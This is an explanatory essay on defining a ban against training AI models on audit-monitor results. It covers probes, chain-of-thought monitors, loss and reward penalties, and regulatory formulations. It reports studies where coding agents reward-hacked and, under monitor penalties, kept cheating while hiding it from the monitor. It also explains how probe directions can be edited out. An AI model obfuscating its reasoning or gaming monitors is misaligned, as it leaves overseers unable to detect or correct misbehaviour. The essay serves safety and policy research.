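# Defining prohibited optimization pressure in a ban on training against AI audit monitors

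## What a ban on training against audit monitors must define

An audit monitor is a tool that an inspector uses to find out whether an AI model misbehaves. The inspector may come from outside the company that built the model or from its own safety team. A ban on training against audit monitors would forbid developers to use a monitor's results to shape a model, because the model can come to pass the monitor without behaving any better. Such a ban is hard to word because the results can influence a model in many ways, from a direct penalty to an engineer's decision to fix a bug.

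### What the monitors look at, and who relies on them

Before a language model produces the next word, each of its layers turns the text into a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes the activations as input and returns a score for a property such as deception. Researchers usually build one by collecting examples they already know to be honest or deceptive and fitting the classifier to tell them apart. In *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, found an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking (exploiting a loophole in a task to collect the reward) and built probes that detect it.

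The other common type of monitor is the CoT monitor, which reads a model's chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning that many recent models write out before they answer or act. The monitor is usually another language model, and it looks for signs of misbehaviour. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, give two reasons why this works. On hard tasks, a model has to write out its reasoning, because the standard architecture has no other working memory for a long chain of steps. On easier tasks, a model tends to write out its reasoning but doesn't have to, so the guarantee is weaker.

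A model's reasoning can contain what its answer hides because developers of reasoning models mostly reward the final answer and leave the reasoning alone. An intent to misbehave can survive in the reasoning even though training punishes any display of it in the answer. In OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), researchers used a simple prompt to have GPT-4o monitor a coding agent during training. The agent often wrote "Let's hack" before it subverted the tests, and the monitor caught far more misbehavior when it could read the reasoning than when it saw only the actions. So much of the chain of thought's value to an inspector comes from the fact that nobody has trained it to look good.

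OpenAI now runs both kinds of monitor in a layered system, described in its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the probes run first. They need little compute and err on the side of false alarms, and OpenAI sends a random 5% of the activity they clear to the next layer in case they missed something. That layer is a model that checks an agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations. OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and reward, skip the probes and go straight to this second layer, which checks them at the end of every turn.

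The ban must prohibit letting a monitor's verdicts shape the model, while still allowing developers to run monitors during training. Running them is ordinary safety practice, and banning it would do harm.

Outside inspectors have begun to depend on the same monitoring tools. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes the terms. Apollo will test four claims, including that training did not incentivize subversion and that the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable. To test them, it gets checkpoints (saved copies of the model's weights from points in training), records of training interventions and access to the monitoring systems. If a developer had trained its model against the monitors such an assessor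 uses, the claim about detectability could appear true even if it were false.

### Why the score stops meaning anything

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the general principle that a measure stops tracking what it measured once people aim at it. Mowshowitz, in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, uses the old example of a town that wants fewer rats and pays a bounty for each tail. People start to farm rats, and the number of tails handed over, once a fair sign of how many wild rats had died, now mostly reflects how many rats people are breeding.

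A monitor's score also becomes less informative when developers train against it, as an invented example shows. Suppose 200 of 1,000 models misbehave, and a monitor flags 90% of the bad models and 5% of the good ones. Then 20 bad models and 760 good ones pass, so a pass lowers the chance that a model misbehaves from 20% to 2.6%. Now suppose developers train against the monitor, and only 100 models misbehave afterwards, but 90 of those no longer show the signs the monitor looks for. Those 90 pass, along with one of the other ten bad models and 855 good ones, so a pass lowers the chance of misbehaviour only from 10% to 9.6%. Fewer models misbehave than before, but the inspector learns almost nothing from the test.

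This is roughly what OpenAI saw when its researchers penalised a coding agent for reasoning that set off the monitor. The agent cheated less often, but the monitor missed nearly all the cheating that remained. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, had made the argument three years earlier, in a passage that Mowshowitz reproduces. He argued that optimizing against a detector of bad thoughts optimizes partly for better thoughts and partly for bad thoughts that are harder to detect. The second outcome is called obfuscation, a change that removes the signs of misbehaviour while the misbehaviour continues.

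A ban would protect the monitor's score only from becoming less reliable through training against it. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, warned against treating untouched reasoning as a complete solution, since a sufficiently capable deceptive model could choose to keep its deception out of its chain of thought. Even if a model was never trained against the monitor, a pass is therefore evidence rather than proof.

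### What "training against a monitor" leaves open

Optimization pressure is any influence of a monitor's verdict on the resulting model. For example, engineers with a probe for deception can add its score to the training loss or subtract it from the reward. They can discard every training sample the probe flags, or save twenty checkpoints and ship the one with the best score. Someone can also read the probe's reports and rewrite a faulty training task by hand. In each case, the resulting model may differ from the one they would have produced without running the probe.

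It comes in four kinds:

- Gradient pressure works by differentiating through the monitor, so that training moves the weights in whatever direction changes its score.
- Reward pressure lets the monitor's score raise or lower the reward for behaviour that the model has sampled.
- Selection pressure lets the monitor's verdict decide which samples, checkpoints or training runs the developer keeps.
- Indirect pressure reaches the monitored signal although no monitor score enters training or selection automatically, as when the engineer rewrites the task.

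In the literature, authors draw the line between "direct" and "indirect" pressure in different places. Some call pressure direct only when training differentiates through the monitor. OpenAI's 2025 paper, in the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, uses "direct optimization pressure" for including a monitor's score in the reward, even though no gradient passes through the monitor. Korbak and colleagues call pressure indirect whenever the reward does not depend on the CoT. In their first example, which involves no monitor, training the final answers to score well with a preference model (a model that predicts which answers people like) can also change the reasoning, since largely the same weights produce both.

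The researcher known as Davidad joked about this confusion in a dialogue where Frog puts the CoT in a box that blocks gradients and declares that no optimization pressure can reach it. Toad points out that there is still selection pressure. A clause against "direct optimization" would be ambiguous in the same way, since a developer who put the monitor's score into the reward would violate the clause under OpenAI's definition but comply with it under the narrower one.

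The second gap is the definition of which monitors the ban covers. Every grader that scores a model's output during training is a monitor in the loose sense, so a ban on training against "monitors" would outlaw most of the training that makes models useful. A ban limited to the exact tool an auditor will use would be too narrow, because a developer could train against a near copy. The ban must also specify whether it protects the tool or the signal the tool depends on. For example, a penalty on long reasoning is not based on any judgement about misbehaviour, but Korbak and colleagues note that it might lead a model to skip important steps. Every CoT monitor would then have less reasoning to examine.

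Then there is the standard by which to judge the act. A ban could turn on intent, on amount or on effect.

Intent is a poor test for prohibited training. A developer who penalises suspicious reasoning normally wants a model that behaves better, and rarely means to deceive the auditor. Developers can also expose a model's reasoning to automated graders by mistake, as OpenAI did in some of its reinforcement-learning runs. A rule that required proof of intent to deceive would miss both cases.

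Limiting the amount of pressure looks more promising, because the harm seems to grow with the pressure. OpenAI reported that light pressure on the chain of thought can produce models that are both more capable and better aligned, but warned that it is hard to measure in practice when a model begins to hide its intent. Mowshowitz read the results as showing that "too much" is a remarkably small amount. A legal limit would need a unit of pressure and a maximum, and neither source provides them.

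People ultimately care about training's effect on monitorability, which OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its plan to cheat is more monitorable than one that leaves it out. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) offers two proxies, legibility (whether a reader can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the reasoning contains the steps the answer needs). Any generally capable language model can score both from a prompt. The scores are useful for tracking drift, but reasoning that scores highly on both can still conceal a motive. OpenAI's researchers could count the hidden cheating in their experiment only because they had built a task where they knew what cheating looked like. They conceded that without such ground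 truth, nobody could tell that the agent was misaligned. An inspector enforcing a rule based on effect would lack that ground truth most of the time.

An effect rule might also require developers to intervene in training to keep a model's reasoning monitorable. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) concerns safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a system's risks are acceptable. A safety case that relies on reading the CoT might need such an intervention, but a ban on every influence from a monitor could forbid it.

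### The formulations that exist

Mowshowitz's 2025 rule is the broadest. If an AI produces an output X by some method M, and a technique T lets people analyse M, developers may train on X, but "Never [M], never [T]." The rule covers probes as well as CoT monitors, and it has no threshold and no exception for good motives. Its reach depends on what counts as training, and his explanation is broader than the rule itself. He writes that any use of information from the CoT monitor that affects "this or any other LLM in any way" is the forbidden sort of optimization pressure. Taken literally, that includes using the information to fix a bug or develop next year's model. He concedes that avoiding all such pressure is "really, really hard", and elsewhere in the post he calls the bits of pressure that a technique yields precious and advises using them wisely. Advice to ration pressure is hard to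 reconcile with "never", so a drafter who wants to turn the post into law has to choose between rationing it and banning it.

OpenAI's advice of March 2025 is much narrower. The company recommended against applying "strong optimization pressure directly to the CoTs of frontier reasoning models". This doesn't cover weak pressure, though OpenAI urged extreme caution there too. It also doesn't cover indirect pressure or training against probes, which take activations as their input. But the advice is broader than a ban on training against monitors in one respect, because it applies to any criterion imposed on the reasoning, including making the CoT fit to show to customers. For that purpose, OpenAI suggested using a separate model to summarise or clean up the reasoning, leaving the original unchanged. OpenAI presented the advice as provisional until researchers understand such pressures better.

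OpenAI's conduct in the same project shows where the company drew the boundary. After the monitor revealed two hacks that had spread through nearly all the training environments, the team patched the environments and continued training. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, the researchers acknowledge that such patching could exert "a very slight evolutionary pressure on the CoT", but say they had found no empirical evidence of it. The patches broke the rule on Mowshowitz's wide reading but did not come close to breaking it on OpenAI's.

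Korbak and Balesni, writing with colleagues from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, each speaking for themselves, list as an open research question "what kinds and amounts of direct and indirect optimization pressure is permissible" before monitorability degrades significantly. They recommend that developers weigh monitorability when deciding what to train and deploy. For example, a developer might return to an earlier checkpoint if monitorability falls during training. A ban on all selection pressure would prohibit this, because the developer is choosing a checkpoint by monitor-related results. In another example, a developer accepts a small loss of monitorability because supervising the reasoning has dramatically improved alignment. Korbak and colleagues also warn that a promise to preserve the chain of thought unconditionally in its present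 form may rule out safety methods that work better. This is the most serious objection to a broad ban from people who share its aim, although they call the existence of such methods plausible but "far from clear".

Policy writers have so far worried more that models will stop reasoning in human language. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a report by Delaney, Guest and Araujo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, starts from the concern that competition will push developers towards such models because they may perform as well at lower cost. It proposes voluntary agreements between companies, domestic policy and international agreements. The choice among them depends on the "monitorability tax", the cost to a developer of keeping its models readable set against the benefit to society. The report also sketches ways to verify compliance. Because it focuses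 mainly on the design of the model and the language it reasons in, a developer could satisfy an agreement of this kind by keeping its model reasoning in English, yet still train that reasoning against a monitor.

OpenAI gave the most concrete formulation on 28 September 2026, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation to continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run, and it offered initial guidelines for what the documentation should contain. One guideline, as paraphrased in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models do not learn to evade chain-of-thought monitoring.

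This guideline avoids disputes over intent, amount and effect because it concerns only access. An inspector with the training code and logs can check whether the grader's input includes the reasoning. But the scope is narrow. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and this one covers only automated graders and the CoT, which leaves out probes and most forms of selection. Other guidelines in the same set even encourage some selection. OpenAI recommends live monitoring with high recall (the share of real misbehaviour that a monitor flags) and an alert that can pause a run automatically. After a pause, somebody must decide whether to resume the run, go back to an earlier checkpoint or start again, and through that decision the monitor's verdict affects the model that eventually ships. Few people would want to forbid the pause, so a ban that covers selection must distinguish an emergency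 stop from a search for a run that passes.

| Formulation | What it opposes | Signal it protects | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mowshowitz, 2025 | Any training on an interpretability technique | CoT, activations and whatever else reveals the method | Whether a bug fix counts as training |
| OpenAI, March 2025 | Strong pressure applied directly | CoT of frontier reasoning models | How much is "strong"; probes |
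| Korbak and colleagues, 2025 | No practice outright | CoT | Which kinds and amounts are tolerable |
| Delaney and colleagues | Abandoning human-language reasoning | CoT | Training that keeps the language and spoils the signal |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Automated graders that see the reasoning | CoT during reinforcement learning | Probes; selection; what follows a pause |

All of these are advice, research agendas or company guidelines. No known clause in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, any statute or any published draft treaty on AI prohibits training on a monitor's results, so there is no legal wording to quote. One may still exist, and a drafter should check the Code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act line by line before calling the ban new. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May, explains how the company's practices align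 with those two instruments and notes that some of its internal practices go beyond current legal requirements, but a company's account of its own compliance cannot settle what the law forbids.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) calls for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. It would use common benchmarks based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, together with other evaluations. The idea builds on an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wanted developers to agree on the monitoring improvements they must make before crossing each threshold. Such a threshold would make the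 ban's definition of prohibited training more important. If permission to build the next model depends on how well monitors perform on the current one, every developer has a reason to raise their measured performance, and training against the monitors used in the measurement is one way to do that.

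## Monitor scores in the loss function

The most direct way to train against a monitor is to include its score in the loss, the number that training reduces. At each step, the training code computes the gradient, the direction of change in the model's weights that would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. Including a probe's score in the loss therefore creates gradient pressure on the weights to lower that score.

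### What the penalty does to the activations

Call the activations that the probe reads h. A linear probe multiplies each number in h by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results, along with a constant b. If w is the list of coefficients, the sum is w·h + b, and the function σ turns it into a score between 0 and 1. A developer who wants a less deceptive model can then train on

L = L_task + λσ(w·h + b)

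where L_task is the ordinary loss and λ sets how heavily the penalty counts.

The derivative of σ is σ(1 − σ), and the gradient of w·h + b with respect to h is w. By the chain rule, the gradient of the penalty with respect to the activations is λσ(1 − σ)w. For a response with a probe score of 0.9, σ(1 − σ) is 0.9 × 0.1, so the gradient is 0.09λw. Gradient descent pushes the activations in the opposite direction, −w.

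Training moves the activations only by changing the model's weights, so they may not move exactly along −w, but the score still falls. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the activations with respect to the weights, and η the step size. One small step on the penalty changes w·h by −0.09ηλ‖Jᵀw‖², which is never positive and doesn't depend on how the model behaves.

The model might lower its score by becoming honest, or it might keep deceiving with shifted activations. Suppose a deceptive answer scores 0.9 and an honest one 0.1, so that w·h + b is about 2.2 and −2.2 respectively. If training lowers both sums by 4.4, the deceptive answer scores 0.1 and the honest one about 0.001. A probe with a cutoff of 0.5 now flags neither answer, although their sums still differ by 4.4.

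Researchers at ETH Zurich and in Tübingen observed this shift in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026). They started with two models that comply with harmful requests, Mistral 7B Instruct and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct without its usual refusals. Their loss combined a probe's score for harmfulness with a penalty for drifting from the original model on ordinary requests. When they kept the probe fixed, the probe's part of the loss fell to zero, but harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The activations for harmful and harmless answers had both shifted across the probe's cutoff. New probes could still distinguish them about as well as before.

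When the researchers instead updated the probe after every step, harmful compliance fell, and a third model, Qwen3-14B, became more honest. Its score on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure contradicts its own stated beliefs, rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe. But the penalty doesn't specify what a good answer looks like. The models trained against harmfulness probes explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests, and often produced disrupted text or treated the request as a harmless one.

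### Why this is the clearest case

A penalty on a probe's score counts as direct pressure under all the competing definitions, so nearly any clause that extends to probes would cover it, but a clause limited to reasoning would not. For example, the *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, recommends that developers "prefer not to train CoTs to 'look nice'", all else equal, which leaves them free to penalise a probe's score.

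Putting a monitor's score in the loss function is also the easiest form of pressure to find in training code. The code has to load the probe's coefficients, collect activations from the right layer and keep the score connected to the gradient calculation, and an inspector can search for each of these steps. Reinforcement learning uses the score as a plain number and sends no gradient through the monitor. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, expects that fitting such methods into a frontier company's training systems would be "a massive pain". If he is right, a developer is unlikely to use them by accident or without leaving evidence of the engineering work. A commenter estimated that the reinforcement-learning version would take only a few days of work, and Nanda conceded that it would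 be easier.

### What happened to detection in the toxicity study

Wehner and Fritz (2025) used almost exactly the loss above in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*. They had Gemma-3-1B, a small model without alignment training, respond to toxic comments from an online dataset. They fitted each probe to the average activations of 500 responses, using labels from a separate toxicity classifier that reads only text.

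Their first method was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example text. They trained on 10,000 samples from the comment dataset and added the fixed probe's score to the loss with λ = 1. They wanted a model to learn from toxic data without becoming as toxic itself.

Their second method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour one response over another. The model produced five responses to each prompt, and they used the probe to pick the least toxic as the preferred response and the most toxic as the rejected one. The probe influenced the training data, but no gradient passed through it. For comparison, they also ran DPO using the text classifier to pick the responses.

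Detection was measured by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random toxic response above a random non-toxic one. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The held-out probes were fitted before training but not used in it.

| Training | Toxic responses | AUC, original probes | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, fresh probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, no probe | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
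| Fine-tuning, one probe in the loss | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning, ten probes in the loss | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |
| DPO, text classifier | 11% | not used | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Before training, 22–23% of responses were toxic. The penalty therefore prevented only a small part of the increase from fine-tuning. With 100 test prompts, the difference between 38% and 35% is three responses. Wehner and Fritz ran each condition once and describe the results as noisy.

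The original probe lost some accuracy when its score was in the loss, but a newly trained probe was as accurate as the original had been. Wehner and Fritz think the penalty lowered all the scores but left their order mostly intact, as in the worked example. AUC depends only on the order, so an auditor who keeps the old cutoff could miss many toxic responses even with an AUC of 0.942.

The largest loss of detection came from DPO with the text classifier, where no probe was used in training. This is a single run, but it suggests that banning probe penalties wouldn't guarantee that probes keep working.

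The study also gives a reason to doubt a rule that caps λ. In a side experiment with ten probes, Wehner and Fritz raised λ from 1 to 1,000 and tried three ways of combining the probes. Toxicity ranged from 32% to 42% with no consistent trend, compared with 40% without a penalty. This may be partly because the factor σ(1 − σ) shrinks towards zero as a score approaches 0 or 1, so even a large λ can have little effect.

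### From toxicity to deception

Toxicity is an easier test case than deception because people can see it in the text of a response. The researchers could therefore label the trained model's responses with an outside classifier and fit a new probe to those labels. An auditor looking for deception has no such classifier. If a model lies convincingly, its lies enter the new probe's training data labeled as honest, and the probe learns the wrong distinction.

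The toxicity result shows that information about a behaviour can stay in a small model's activations after mild pressure, but not that an auditor could recover it when the behaviour is hidden. Wehner and Fritz raise a related doubt about their DPO runs, where they couldn't tell whether the model had stopped toxic reasoning or had only stopped producing toxic text.

The honesty experiment in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* comes closer to an audit. After training, fresh probes separated lies from honest answers with an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99, about the same as before. But the models had been instructed to lie, so the researchers knew which answers were lies. On MASK, where the pressure to lie is less explicit, probes fitted to the instructed lies reached an AUC of only 0.73 before training and 0.69 to 0.72 after it, so detection was already weak there and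 training made it only slightly worse. Neither result comes from testing a model that hides a lie from an auditor on its own initiative.

### Copies, directions and edits

A ban on using "the monitor's score as a loss term" would be simple to read, but a developer could get the same result in other ways, most obviously by penalising the score from a copy of the monitor. An exact copy of the probe produces the same gradient, so the ban has to treat it as the monitor.

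A probe that the developer fits to different examples is harder to classify under the ban. Wehner and Fritz compared ten toxicity probes fitted to different samples of the same data. The average cosine similarity between the probes' coefficient vectors was 0.25, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. At that similarity, if two probes' vectors have equal magnitude, pushing the activations directly against one probe moves the other's weighted sum a quarter as far. Training against the developer's probe would therefore put some pressure on the auditor's probe, even if the developer had never seen it.

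A developer could also take w from the probe and add λw·h to the loss. The code would never compute the probe's score, but the gradient would be λw, in the same direction as before. At a score of 0.9, it would be about eleven times as large as the original penalty's gradient, and it wouldn't shrink as the score fell.

Some methods use a direction without penalising anything. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) describes preventive steering, which adds an "evil" direction to a model's activations during training so that the model has less need to develop the trait itself to fit the data. Researchers compute this direction as the difference between the model's average activations under an "evil" prompt and a "helpful" one. They are still examining the side effects of such steering. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) audits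 how steering for sycophancy and hallucination affects refusals in three open models. The added direction is a constant, so no gradient has to pass through a monitor. But an auditor can use the same direction as a monitor by measuring how far a model's activations lie along it.

Without any training, an engineer can edit the weights so that the activations at the probe's layer have no component along w. Then w·h is zero and the probe returns the same score, σ(b), for every input. Such edits can also change behaviour drastically. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, removing the direction associated with refusal from the standard Llama 3 8B Instruct raised its harmfulness score from 0.09 to 0.76.

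A ban on every loss that involves activations would be too broad. *In-Training Defenses* also tests a penalty on the distance between a model's activations and those of the original model, which limits how much fine-tuning can change the model. The ban would prohibit this penalty even though the penalty uses neither a monitor nor a direction taken from one.

| Practice | "The monitor's score as a loss term" | "Differentiates through the monitor or anything derived from it" |
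|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the probe's score | Covered | Covered |
| Penalty on an exact copy | Arguable | Covered |
| Penalty on a probe fitted to other data | Probably not covered | Arguable |
| Penalty on w·h | Not covered | Covered |
| Adding the probe's direction during training | Not covered | Probably not covered |
| Editing the direction out of the weights | Not covered | Not covered |
| Penalty on distance from the original model | Not covered | Not covered |

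The second wording is better. It also covers a developer who computes λσ(1 − σ)w by hand and adds it to the gradient without changing the loss, and it excludes a score that the code reports alongside the loss but blocks from the gradient. Its verb is too narrow to cover steering and weight edits, so the clause should also forbid using the monitor, or anything derived from it, to alter activations during training or to edit weights. "Derived from" would still need a limit, since a developer can arrive at nearly the same direction independently.

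### The case for allowing some of it

Nanda argues that all training optimizes a proxy for what developers want. Developers already reward answers that look good to a judge, and he sees no fundamental reason why that should be acceptable while training on internals is forbidden. Which does more harm is an empirical question. Using internals may also make some goals easier to specify, such as that a model act for the right reasons rather than behave well only because it detected that it was being watched. He argues that researchers should find out whether the technique works, but doesn't claim that frontier companies should adopt it now.

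He also doubts that training will always defeat the probe. Gradient descent tends to take the easiest route to a lower loss, so if a model can do its task equally well by behaving properly, the probe only has to make evasion harder than good behaviour. He worries more about developers who keep refitting a probe during training, because the model might end up with nothing that any probe can read. The Zurich and Tübingen experiments give limited evidence against that fear, since fresh probes still worked after 30 to 50 steps of such training. But when the researchers refitted probes from scratch at every step, some later layers became harder to read.

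The main reply, from a commenter on Nanda's post, is that safety depends on having a detector that hasn't been used in training. If developers train on behaviour, an auditor can still check the chain of thought and then the activations. If they train on the activations and the bad behaviour disappears, the activations may be obfuscated too, and the auditor has no other detector to fall back on. Nanda answers that "internals" covers many tools, and that other kinds of probe may still work when linear ones fail.

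This disagreement leaves room for a ban that protects audit monitors but permits training on other probes. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* favours this kind of split, with some proxies used for training and others for evaluation. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* suggests instead that a company that trains on interpretability tools should have to run its evaluations on the model from before that training, and publish that model too. This would preserve an unaffected model to examine, but the evaluations would provide little information about what the later training had changed.

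The commenter also objects that companies tend to assume a useful technique causes no obfuscation until somebody shows that it does. Nanda thinks outsiders could easily test for this. They can on open models, but to test a company's unreleased model they would need access to its weights and training records, and a detector that the company hadn't trained against.

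## Monitor scores in the reinforcement-learning reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a reward function scores each attempt, and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. Developers can include a monitor by lowering the reward of any attempt it flags. Because the training code uses only a number, the monitor can equally well be a probe, a CoT monitor or a person who presses a button.

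### What the monitor contributes to the gradient

Let y be one attempt, π(y) the probability that the model produces it, R(y) the task reward and M(y) the monitor's score. A developer who subtracts the score with weight λ wants to maximise the average of R(y) − λM(y). The usual method, the policy gradient, samples attempts and moves the weights along the average of

(R(y) − λM(y)) ∇ log π(y)

Here ∇ log π(y) is the direction of change in the weights that makes the attempt y more likely. The bracket sets the size and sign of the step in that direction. The monitor's score appears only in the bracket, so it can change the step for an attempt the model has already sampled, but it adds no direction of its own.

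If a probe reads the model's own activations, its score depends on the weights as well as the text, so the full derivative of the average penalty has a second term, −λ∇M(y). This term is the gradient pressure that a probe penalty in the loss creates, and policy-gradient code leaves it out. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) proves this and concludes that a probe penalty in the reward makes flagged attempts less likely but doesn't directly push the model to write the same text with different activations.

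The model can still learn to get past the monitor. Suppose it makes four attempts at one task. The first two pass the tests by cheating and the other two fail, so the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm, subtracts the group's mean from each reward to get that attempt's advantage, and makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose the monitor flags only the first cheat and the developer sets that attempt's reward to 0, which is the same as subtracting M with λ = 1.

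| Attempt | Reward | Advantage | Reward with the monitor | Advantage with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheat, flagged | 1 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Cheat, not flagged | 1 | +0.5 | 1 | +0.75 |
| Failure | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Failure | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.25 |

The penalty discourages the first cheat, but it also lowers the group's mean reward from 0.5 to 0.25, so the second cheat's advantage rises by half. Many implementations also divide by the group's standard deviation, in which case that advantage rises from +1 to about +1.73. If the monitor had flagged both cheats, every reward would have been 0 and the model would have learned nothing from the batch. If the monitor keeps missing the same kind of cheat, the model will produce more of that kind, even though no gradient has passed through the monitor.

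### OpenAI's experiment with a chain-of-thought monitor

Most later work on this practice starts from an experiment that OpenAI published in March 2025. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues trained a reasoning model less capable than the company's best at the time. Each task gave the model a small codebase with some failing unit tests (short programs that check whether code works), and the model earned its reward by making all the tests pass.

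The researchers told the agent not to edit the tests or the software that ran them, but left it able to, so that a program could recognise cheating. They counted an attempt as cheating if the final code passed every test as the agent had left it, but failed at least one after they undid the agent's changes to the tests. This definition misses other kinds of cheating, such as writing the expected answers into the code, so the true rate may be higher than the measured one.

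The monitor was GPT-4o with a prompt. It read only the agent's chain of thought, not the code, because the researchers wanted to study pressure on the reasoning in isolation. The monitor stayed fixed during the experiment.

Without the monitor in the reward, the agent cheated more as training went on, and it wrote openly that it intended to. By about halfway through, the monitor caught almost all of the cheating.

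The researchers then changed the reward so that an attempt earned credit only if it passed the tests without triggering the monitor. Throughout training, the agent wrote more honest solutions than the baseline agent. It cheated no more often than the baseline early on, and less over the whole of training. But it continued to cheat at a significant rate, and the monitor's recall fell to nearly zero. OpenAI called the gain in capability small and doubted that it was worth the loss of the monitor.

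An inspector who can no longer learn anything from a model's reasoning has to rely on its actions. The same project's comparison of monitors on a frontier model gives a rough idea of how many more hacks the inspector would miss. On the two widespread hacks that the team later patched, the monitor caught 95% of cases when it could read the reasoning and 60% when it saw only the actions. The model and the hacks were different from those in the reward experiment, so the figures don't carry over exactly.

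Baker and colleagues also note that cheating this simple could get past their monitor only because it didn't see the agent's actions. A more complicated hack may be harder to leave out of the written reasoning, because the agent may need to plan it there. They expect this protection to weaken as models learn to do more without written reasoning.

### Probe penalties that produced honest models

Several later experiments put a monitor's score in the reward and got better results. Taufeeque and colleagues used a deception probe in a task that encouraged cheating. The model had to write a short Python function and could see the test that would score it. Because of a length penalty, the highest-scoring strategy was to copy the expected answer from the test.

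The researchers varied the weights on the probe's score and on a second penalty, which grew with the KL divergence between the trained model and the original. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, so this penalty keeps the model's writing close to what it was before training. Raising either weight made training more likely to produce an honest model. When both were high enough, the honest models passed the tests as often as models that had never had an incentive to cheat. This held for all four models they studied.

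The probe penalty reduced the reward for cheating that the probe detected. The KL penalty discouraged both the cheats and the unusual responses that got past the probe, because the original model would rarely have written either. With weaker penalties, some models kept cheating in ways that the probe scored as harmless. By the end of training, these models often had lower deception scores than the honest ones, so an inspector who ranked models by probe score would have rated some of the cheating models as the most honest.

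Jiang, Li and colleagues found a similarly large effect on behaviour in a harder setting. In *HACKTRACE* (2026), they had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, solve competitive programming problems over up to three rounds of writing and testing code. Their monitor reads the model's activations as the model writes. A strong penalty based on this monitor cut cheats from 82–91% of passing solutions to 1–5%. The model kept its honest, correct solutions, and the monitor stayed accurate as the model changed. A detector that read only the text lost its accuracy when used in the same way.

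Jiang and colleagues trained their monitor to recognise attempts to cheat, including failed ones. A failed cheat and an honest failure normally both earn no reward. If the penalty applies to the attempt, the failed cheat earns less, and the model learns to avoid cheating before a cheat succeeds. On problems where the agent was free to edit the tests, monitors trained only on successful cheats ranked cheating attempts above honest ones at most 65% of the time, compared with at least 96% for monitors trained on attempts.

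### Goodfire's feature rewards

Developers can also use a monitor's score to reward good behaviour. Goodfire developed one such method, called reinforcement learning from feature rewards. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used it to reduce Gemma-3-12B-IT's hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as fact.

One probe locates the factual claims in the model's answer, and another estimates whether each claim is false. If the second probe flags a claim, the model must keep, retract or correct it. Further probes then score the retraction or correction. The reward is this score multiplied by ratings of how legible the text is and whether it stays on topic. The researchers had trained the probes to imitate the judgements of a much larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which checked claims with a web search. They estimate that using Gemini for the first 300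 training steps would have cost about $344,000, compared with about $3,800 for the probes. Developers therefore have a financial reason to use probes in the reward.

The trained model, together with its probes, hallucinated 58% less than the original model. Only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from the model making fewer false claims by itself. Another 13 came from corrections fixing errors, and 35 came from the model writing more carefully after corrections were inserted partway through its answer. The 58% figure also depends on choosing the best of 32 candidate corrections. The model made about 63 factual claims per answer both before and after training, so the improvement didn't come from saying less.

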